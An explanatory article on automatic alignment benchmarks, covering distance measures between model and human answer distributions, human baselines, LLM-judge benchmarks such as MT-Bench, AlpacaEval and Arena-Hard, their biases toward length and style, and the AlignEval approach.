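# Automatic alignment benchmarks for language models and how they measure differences from human populations

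## What alignment benchmarks measure, and how two distributions are compared

An automatic alignment benchmark tests how well a language model follows instructions or fits people's preferences and opinions, without asking people about each new model. It consists of a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can give many models the same test. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and it writes an answer by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities.

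Developers usually make an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to respond to requests. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes two common parts of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model further to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international assessment by AI scientists.

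### Two meanings of "aligned with people"

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, includes the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose 60% of residents would expand them broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions, and 10% would keep current car access. These shares are the residents' answer distribution, written as 60/30/10.

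A model that always recommends broad expansion gives the answer that most residents prefer. It would do well on a benchmark that records which of two answers a typical rater, or a second model standing in for the rater, picks. But it represents the residents poorly, since four in ten of them disagree with that answer. A model whose answers split 60/30/10 over many runs would match the residents exactly, but it would do worse on the benchmark because four in ten of its answers would be ones that most residents do not favour.

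Standard post-training aims at the first target. Sorensen and colleagues point out that RLHF rests on the assumption that models should fit the "average" human preference, so it treats disagreement between people as noise. They also compared several base models with their post-trained versions on survey questions. After post-training, the Jensen-Shannon distance (explained below) from US respondents' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and for one OpenAI pair the distance fell on a personality questionnaire, so the results are only early evidence that post-training moves models away from human answer distributions.

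Sorensen and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, that is, do justice to people who disagree. A model shows *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable viewpoints on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A reply that set out all three positions on car-free streets would pass, regardless of what share of residents held each one. It is hard to decide which viewpoints belong in the window, because a window that is too wide makes weak claims seem as credible as strong ones.

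*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to answer faithfully from a stated perspective. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout. A changed answer doesn't show that the model has this ability, because the change may reflect a stereotype of people with that perspective rather than their actual views.

*Distributional pluralism* holds when a model is as likely to give each answer as a named population is. To match the city's residents, a model would give the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This kind of pluralism requires a definite population and data on what its members think, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Whether a general-purpose assistant should match any population is disputed, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that it should in settings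 such as customer support. Distributional pluralism can also conflict with Overton pluralism, because it has the model voice the 10% view in one reply out of ten rather than mention it in every reply.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A test of distributional pluralism must measure how far a model's answers are from people's. Suppose two models answer the question about car-free streets many times. Model A answers 90/10/0, which inflates the majority and drops the smallest group. Model B answers 30/60/10, which keeps the smallest group at its true size but swaps the two larger ones, so a minority position looks like the majority's.

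Write $p_i$ for the share of people who choose answer $i$ and $q_i$ for the model's share. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) interpret it as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other. In one of their survey questions, on worry about paying bills, 34% of the US public answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12%, 43% and 45%. The distance is 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers to match the public's distribution.

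Total variation is ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.30 for model A and ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.30 for model B. In either case, 30 of every 100 residents would have to change their answers to match the model, so total variation does not distinguish the model that erased a group from the one that kept it.

Nor does it matter to total variation whether people move to a neighbouring answer or to the opposite one. The Wasserstein distance adds this. It is the least amount of probability times distance that must move to turn one distribution into the other, and on an ordered scale with equal steps it has a simple form:

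$$W(p,q)=\sum_r |F_p(r)-F_q(r)|$$

Here $F_p(r)$ is the cumulative share, the proportion of people who choose answer $r$ or any answer before it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) divides $W$ by the length of the scale, so the result lies between 0 and 1. To match model A's distribution, 20 of every 100 residents must move one step and 10 must move two, so $W$ is 0.40, or 0.20 after dividing by the scale's length of two. To match model B's, 30 must move one step, so $W$ is 0.30, or 0.15 after dividing.

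Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers, such as those from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a ten-point scale for this reason. For answers with no order, such as the names of political parties, Williams and colleagues switch to total variation, which they note is the special case of Wasserstein distance where any two different answers are equally far apart. Imposing an arbitrary order on such answers could change which of two models appears closer to the residents. If the least popular answer were in the middle of the scale instead of at the end, model A, which erased a group, would score 0.25 and model B 0.30, so A would appear closer.

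A further measure comes from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, grows as $q$ gives less probability to answers that are common in $p$. As Wu and Bodhwani warn, it becomes infinite as soon as $q$ gives no probability to an answer that occurs in $p$, and so it is infinite from the residents to model A. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

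$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|m)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite, and with logarithms to base 2 it lies between 0 and 1. It does not depend on the order of the answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the opinions that reward models score highly, therefore uses a Jensen-Shannon measure for unordered answers and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. Values from different papers may not be directly comparable, because many papers report the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence and looks much larger. The two best-known benchmarks built on opinion surveys, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, also use different measures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its Wasserstein distance to OpinionQA and its Jensen-Shannon distance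 to GlobalOpinionQA, and averages the two with equal weight.

Entropy, finally, describes one distribution and compares nothing:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. With three possible answers, the maximum is 1.58 bits. Researchers compare the entropy of the model's answers with that of the human answers to see whether the model's are too concentrated. The measures for the car-free streets question are as follows.

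| Measure | Residents | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 60/30/10 | 90/10/0 | 30/60/10 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein distance, divided by scale length | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.30 |

Entropy shows that model A differs from the residents, because its answers have little more than a third of the entropy of theirs. Model B has exactly the same entropy as the residents even though its majority answer differs from theirs, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares and not on which answers they belong to.

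### Why no single number shows whether dissent is lost

Neither Wasserstein distance nor Jensen-Shannon divergence detects the missing group, even though both place model B closer to the residents. A third model that answers 50/50/0 never gives the smallest group's answer, yet it is closer to the residents than model B is on total variation (0.20), on normalised Wasserstein distance (0.10) and, slightly, on Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.0715 against 0.0735). If the answers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, it also matches the residents' average of 1.5 exactly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) warns more generally that a model may agree with the human mean while its answers vary far too little. In an even smaller example from Wu and Bodhwani, people answer 70/20/10 and a model answers 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

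So testing whether a model still gives dissenting answers requires looking for them directly. The simplest check, which model B passes and model A fails, is to list the answers that people give and the model does not.

A second check divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's, and it works even when no answer has disappeared completely. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for individual survey participants, uses this ratio. With the answers numbered as before, the ratio is 0.45 for model A and 0.89 for model B. The paper also takes the exponential of entropy to get an effective number of answers, which is 2.45 out of three for the residents and 1.38 for model A. The paper's simulated participants gave less varied answers than real ones and used fewer of the options. On each of 28 outcomes in the SocSci210 dataset, they all gave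 the same answer. The paper reports these cases separately and leaves them out of its median ratio, which therefore understates the collapse.

Models can also produce distributions that are more dispersed than the real ones. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found this when they asked eight models to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of a described group over the answers. But a ratio above 1 is not evidence of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani note that high entropy may reflect real disagreement or just unsupported uncertainty, and that a concentrated distribution is correct where people agree.

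For longer answers in free text there are no fixed options to count, and the natural check is coverage: of the viewpoints that people hold, how many does the model express? Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the proportion of the model's viewpoints that people in fact support:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

$O_H$ is the set of viewpoints with human support, and $O_M$ is the set that the model produces. If validity were not also measured, a model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate. Model A covers two of the three viewpoints, and model B covers all three. Coverage doesn't measure how often a model produces each viewpoint, so, like entropy, it doesn't detect model B's wrong majority. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) applies a measure of coverage to open-ended writing and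 finds that models fall furthest short of people at the periphery, among the responses least like the rest.

All of these checks can miss errors within groups if the researcher runs them only on the population as a whole. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that reverses the groups gets the total exactly right, with a total variation distance of zero, but is off by 0.6 for each group. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) found a related failure between countries. It audited four models with three prompting methods, and the method that conventional distance measures most often favoured also flattened differences between countries the most in all eight combinations of model and survey topic. Williams and colleagues add that people who hold one view tend to hold certain others. They compared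 a model fine-tuned on text from particular groups with one that was only instructed to answer as a member of the group. The fine-tuned model came closer on individual questions, the instructed model did slightly better on the correlations between questions, and neither reproduced the human pattern.

### Why a human baseline is needed

So far the residents' 60/30/10 has stood as a known fact. In practice it comes from a sample, and a different sample would give somewhat different shares. A model that knew the true distribution perfectly would therefore still score above zero. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for how far above. With $n$ respondents, the observed share for answer $i$ typically misses the true share by about $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. Treating the misses as normally distributed and adding up their average sizes gives

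$$E[\mathrm{TV}]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For a 60/30/10 split of answers, the predicted sampling noise is about 0.05 with 100 respondents and about 0.11 with 20. For four equally popular answers, it is 0.07 with 100 respondents and 0.15 with 20. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula on real data by splitting respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between the halves, which can only come from sampling. The observed noise was 1.01 to 1.02 times the prediction.

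Sampling noise matters for minorities because small groups have few respondents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* has groups of 350 and groups of 15. In a random sample of 15, a view that 10% of people hold will be absent about one time in five, and a model that correctly gave it 10% would then be penalized. Sampling noise can also produce false findings. Earlier work had suggested that models are worst at simulating people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, and the raw figures of Rennard and Xypolopoulos seemed to show the same. But 0.099 of the 0.277 error for Republican atheists was sampling noise, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. With the noise removed, models no longer appeared to be worse at simulating unusual people.

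A human baseline deals with this problem. The researcher gives the same test to a second human sample, scores it against the first, and compares the model's score with the result. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) shows how much this can change the interpretation of a score. When people and models applied detailed labels to political speech, the models as a group were at a total variation distance of 0.49 from the people. Two groups of the people were 0.45 from each other, and a randomised baseline scored 0.75. The models were therefore nearly as close to people as people were to one another, although 0.49 would look large on its own. With broader labels, the models compared much less well, at 0.32 from the people against 0.19 between people. On measures where higher is better, the baseline similarly lowers the score to expect from a model. In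 *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, a held-out fifth of the real participants reached only about 0.83 on the composite score.

The baseline depends on sample size, so a fair comparison has to account for it. The held-out fifth in *Plausible but Not Valid* had 53 people, while the simulated samples had 100, so the paper added more human reference samples at the larger size. A model can also score better than the baseline. Compared with a sample of 100 residents, a second sample of 100 would score about 0.07 on total variation because both samples are noisy, while a perfect model would score 0.05 because only the human sample is noisy. Models can beat the human baseline on correlations too. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents in half 1,000 times and compared the two halves' ideological differences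 across questions, which had an average correlation of 0.35. A model fine-tuned on data from two years earlier reached 0.47 with a half-sample, so it predicted that half's results better than the other half did.

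## Benchmarks scored by another model: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Comparing answer distributions requires many people's answers to every question. As Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues observed in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), the most common benchmarks in alignment research do not collect them. A second language model, called the LLM judge, evaluates the tested model's answers in place of a human rater.

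The main attraction of using a model as the judge is that it is cheap. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid people $20 to judge 20 questions for MT-Bench, the first of these benchmarks (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Arena-Hard, a later benchmark, gets 1,000 verdicts from a model for about the same sum. The scores below are from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that are long outdated, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but researchers still use the method.

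### From prompts to a ranking

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard share the following procedure, and MT-Bench can follow it too.

1. The developers fix a set of prompts. MT-Bench has 80, AlpacaEval 805 and Arena-Hard 500.
2. Each model under test answers every prompt. So does a baseline model, which stays the same for all of them.
3. The judge receives a prompt, the two answers without the models' names, and instructions. MT-Bench's instructions tell it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to explain itself briefly, and then to name the better answer or declare a tie. They also tell it to ignore the answers' order and length.
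4. Because judges often favour whichever answer comes first, the program shows each pair twice with the order swapped, or picks the order at random.
5. The program averages the verdicts into a win rate and sorts the models by it.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model $m$ against a baseline $b$ as

$$\text{win rate}(m,b)=100\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} f(x)$$

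where $N$ is the number of prompts and $f(x)$ is the judge's probability that $m$ gave the better answer to prompt $x$. A judge that only names a winner gives an $f(x)$ of 0 or 1. The baseline has a win rate of 50% against itself.

### MT-Bench and the first catalogue of judges' biases

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. Each question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. For the usual MT-Bench score, the judge, GPT-4, grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline. The score is the average of the 160 grades.

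The paper's more lasting contribution was to test the judges. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. GPT-4's consistency was 86% in mathematics and coding but 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities, where people's tastes and opinions presumably count for more. The test was hard because the paired answers were often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time.

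To correct for answer order, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and called everything else a tie. AlignEval, a later benchmark, discards items on which its judge is inconsistent. Under either method, the final score no longer shows which questions were close.

Judges also favoured long answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. In a test with mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, even though it could solve such problems when asked directly. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 solved the problem first and consulted its own solution while judging.

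A fourth suspicion was that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether judges favour their own answers.

### AlpacaEval's correction for length

AlpacaEval's instructions represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

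AlpacaEval's developers did not at first correct for length, because the people in their data also favoured longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the judge model's preference for length was easy to exploit. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers with answers it gave under other instructions. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

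Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ wins on }x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the general gap in quality between model and baseline. The middle term depends on the difference in answer length, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

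With the correction, the gap between concise and detailed answers narrowed, with win rates of 41.9% and 51.6% respectively. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that they had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

The length correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut short every answer except the best ones, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, and the altered model's win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects reduced it to 12.2%, so the trick still works, but less well.

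### Arena-Hard's automatic selection of hard prompts

Arena-Hard chose its prompts differently. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and a program grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt from zero to seven, with one point for each quality it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues dropped prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five, then picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

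The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt and then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues also extended length correction to cover headings, bold type and lists. On the uncorrected benchmark, an instruction to be detailed raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the model scored 39.8 with the instruction and 41.7 without it.

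The selection helps to rank models. In a comparison that used only one order, the 500 selected prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for two random sets of 500 prompts. But the selection also limits the kinds of preference the benchmark can measure. A question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets would probably fail the filter, because it asks for no precisely defined output and has no technically correct answer. Li and colleagues concede that the seven qualities may favour technical subjects. Questions that divide people because of their values are likely to be rare in the benchmark.

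### Who votes on Chatbot Arena, and how votes become one score

All three benchmarks are judged against Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It began in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, and later became a separate platform. By 2025 it had collected over three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, without payment or registration. A visitor types any request, reads two anonymous answers side by side and clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that by January 2024 some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, and that 77% of the conversations were in English.

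Arena's voters are self-selected, and little is known about them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a log that identifies each voter only by a code derived from their network address. The log records the language and length of the conversation, but not the voter's age, country or politics. Arena's votes therefore do not show how answers are distributed in any named population, and nobody can use this log to check whether, for example, older voters prefer different models.

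To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength $\xi$:

$$P(m\text{ beats }m')=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

They choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and weight the votes so that every pair of models counts equally, even though the site shows closely matched pairs more often. If 60% of voters prefer one model to another, the gap in strength is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

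A single strength score per model doesn't show whether groups of people have different tastes. A model can have a 60% win rate because a fixed 40% of people always prefer the other model, or because everyone prefers it six times out of ten.

These scores also don't measure whether people like either answer. Chen and colleagues tracked 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among both returning and new voters. Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so people had become harder to please without changing how they ranked the models.

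### How closely the judges match people

The often-repeated figure that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from Zheng and colleagues. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties included, the figures were 66%, 63% and 33%.

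GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly always on very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, so many of the comparisons behind the average were easy. GPT-4 may also have influenced some of the human votes. When a person disagreed with it, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning and asked for a reaction, and in 34% of cases the person was willing to switch.

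A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore beat the human baseline, even if it understands people no better than they understand each other.

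The proper ceiling is how often a person agrees with the majority, which Zheng and colleagues put at 90% without ties and 81% with ties. GPT-4's 85% without ties is close to that ceiling, but its 66% with ties is well below it.

Later benchmarks mostly rely on a different test. Their developers rank a set of models by win rate, rank the same models by Arena score, and calculate Spearman's coefficient:

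$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Dubois and colleagues found that the length correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, an improvement just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Li and colleagues used 20 leading models and got correlations of 0.92 for the corrected AlpacaEval, 0.90 for MT-Bench and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. When they removed the influence of style from both Arena-Hard and the human votes, the correlation reached 0.986.

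These figures depend heavily on which models are included, because a mixture of very good and very bad models is easy to rank. MT-Bench reached 0.90 even though its scores separated only 22.6% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested which components of the benchmarks most affect how well their rankings match Arena's. They ranked 18 models using two sets of prompts, 12 judges, several types of verdict and several ways of combining verdicts. Arena-Hard's prompts produced rankings closer to Arena's than AlpacaEval's prompts did in every pairwise set-up they tabulated for their four main judges. The choice of judge mattered even more. With Arena-Hard's prompts and plain win-or-lose verdicts, the correlation with Arena was 0.94 when GPT-4 Turbo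 was the judge, 0.93 with the freely available Llama 3.1 70B and 0.28 with Llama 2 7B. The Bradley-Terry model and a simple count of wins produced almost the same rankings.

Arena-Hard's five-point scale, which records how strongly the judge preferred an answer, generally produced worse rankings than win-or-lose verdicts. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation was 0.66 for the five-point scale and 0.88 for win-or-lose verdicts. A developer who wants the best correlation therefore has a reason to leave out the strength of the judge's preference.

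Gao and colleagues also found that agreement fell sharply for almost every set-up, by 25 points in one case, when they counted only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings. This happened even though they had excluded pairs that the human votes could not separate. The drop matters because developers often use these benchmarks to choose between versions of the same model. They also found that the judges that best predicted people's choices on single items did not reliably produce the best rankings. In a ranking, errors in opposite directions cancel out, while a small bias towards one model adds up over hundreds of prompts.

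### Style over substance

A judge can reproduce people's ranking for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the answers. Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as an overall one. Averaged across four judges, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

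Those correlations could mislead, because a model that writes well may also be right more often, and because the judge gave all its verdicts in the same reply. To avoid this problem, Feuer and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took the answers of their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and changed one thing about them in each test.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
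|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone, same facts | 96% |

A long answer with one false fact can still be at least as good as the baseline's, so some leniency is reasonable. A judge that penalizes an irritating tone seven times as heavily as a serious error is harder to defend. The judge here was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, and stronger judges may notice more errors.

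People's votes have a similar but milder weakness. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which both consist largely of questions with known answers. Arena had correlations of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. A judge that matches Arena closely will therefore share some of the voters' bias toward presentation, and this judge seems to have added more of that bias.

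### How a 60% majority becomes 100%

Suppose that on every prompt 60% of people prefer model X's answer to the baseline's, and the judge always picks X's. The benchmark then reports a 100% win rate for X. This correctly ranks X above the baseline, but it doesn't show that 40% of people disagreed with the judge on each prompt.

Rank correlation cannot detect this. For example, four models might each be compared with a baseline on 500 prompts, with people splitting 60 to 40 for or against the model on every prompt. Most people prefer model A to the baseline on all the prompts, model B on 90% of them, model C on 20% and model D on none. The models' average shares of the human vote are then 60%, 58%, 44% and 40%. A "majority judge" always picks the answer that most people prefer. A "proportional judge" has win rates that differ only slightly from the human shares.

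| Model | Human vote | Majority judge | Proportional judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 58% |
| B | 58% | 90% | 59% |
| C | 44% | 20% | 44% |
| D | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Average error (points) | – | 34 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with people | – | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The majority judge gets a perfect Spearman correlation although its win rates are off by 34 points on average. The proportional judge is off by less than one point but gets 0.8, because it puts A and B in the wrong order. Spearman's formula uses only ranks, so the coefficient is exactly 1 whenever a judge keeps the models in the right order, even if it turns a narrow majority into unanimity.

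The other common checks don't help, and some favour the majority judge. On a prompt that splits people 60/40, the majority judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picked each answer as often as people do would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), the same rate at which two people agree. Checking how well a benchmark separates models also favours exaggeration. If verdicts vary as people's do, a 60% win rate over 500 prompts has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, too large to distinguish it reliably from 58%, whereas 100% and 90% are easy to tell apart.

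Li and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for more than rank order, the Brier score. They point out that Spearman's coefficient treats a benchmark that gives model X a 60% chance of being better than model Y the same as one that gives it 90%. These percentages express confidence that X is better overall, not the share of voters who prefer it. If X is better, the benchmark that gave it 90% gets the better Brier score.

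AlpacaEval could in principle preserve a 60/40 split in human preferences, since its judge returns a probability and might return 0.6. Even then, an overall win rate of 60% could mean that people were divided 60/40 on every prompt, or that they all preferred X on 60% of the prompts and all preferred the baseline on the rest. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the judge's result on each prompt with several human votes on that prompt.

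Zheng and colleagues plotted the average win rates of six models under GPT-4 and under human judges, and the two curves were close. But the six models differed greatly in quality, which left people little to disagree about, so the comparison is a weak test of how far model judges exaggerate human majorities.

### How reliable single judgments are

Work from 2026 has turned from rankings to single verdicts, and it shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, respectively. But their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed with one another almost perfectly. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so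 the result provides little evidence about strong judges.

Adding more judges does not fully solve the problem either. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, examined existing verdicts from a panel of 17 judges on 17,325 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The panel's majority contradicted the human vote on 34% of them. Even when the judges were unanimous, they sometimes disagreed with the voter. Ba and colleagues suggest that judges with overlapping training data and similar post-training can agree for the same wrong reason.

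They therefore built a risk score that needs no human labels. It rises when the panel's overall verdict is uncertain, when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and when verdicts change with the order of the answers. In the half of the comparisons with the lowest risk scores, the panel's verdict contradicted the human vote 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler methods.

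Ba and colleagues count every contradiction as the panel's error, but each Arena comparison has only one human vote. On a prompt that divides people 60 to 40, a panel that correctly picks the majority's answer will contradict the voter 40% of the time. Some of the 34% must therefore come from voters who disagree with the majority rather than from panel errors. The size of that share can't be determined from one vote per comparison.

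## AlignEval: ranking models by how well they judge

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard all need a judge to read every new model's answers. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) proposes AlignEval, in which the new model acts as the judge and writes no answers. It reads pairs of existing answers, picks the better one in each pair, and is scored on how well its choices match those of a stronger model. The idea is that a model that recognises good answers will also tend to write them. Since the answers and the stronger model's verdicts are fixed in advance, testing another model requires no separate judge. Liu and colleagues put the cost of judging each tested model at $10 for AlpacaEval, $20 for Arena-Hard and nothing for AlignEval.

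### Generation-evaluation consistency

Liu and colleagues call the property they rely on generation-evaluation consistency and define it as

$$c(\mathcal{M};J,\mathcal{I})=\mathcal{C}\big(R^{(g)},R^{(e)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of models, $J$ is a reference judge and $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of prompts. $R^{(g)}$ ranks the models by how highly $J$ rates their answers, and $R^{(e)}$ ranks them by how closely their own verdicts match $J$'s. $\mathcal{C}$ is a correlation between the two rankings, in this case Spearman's.

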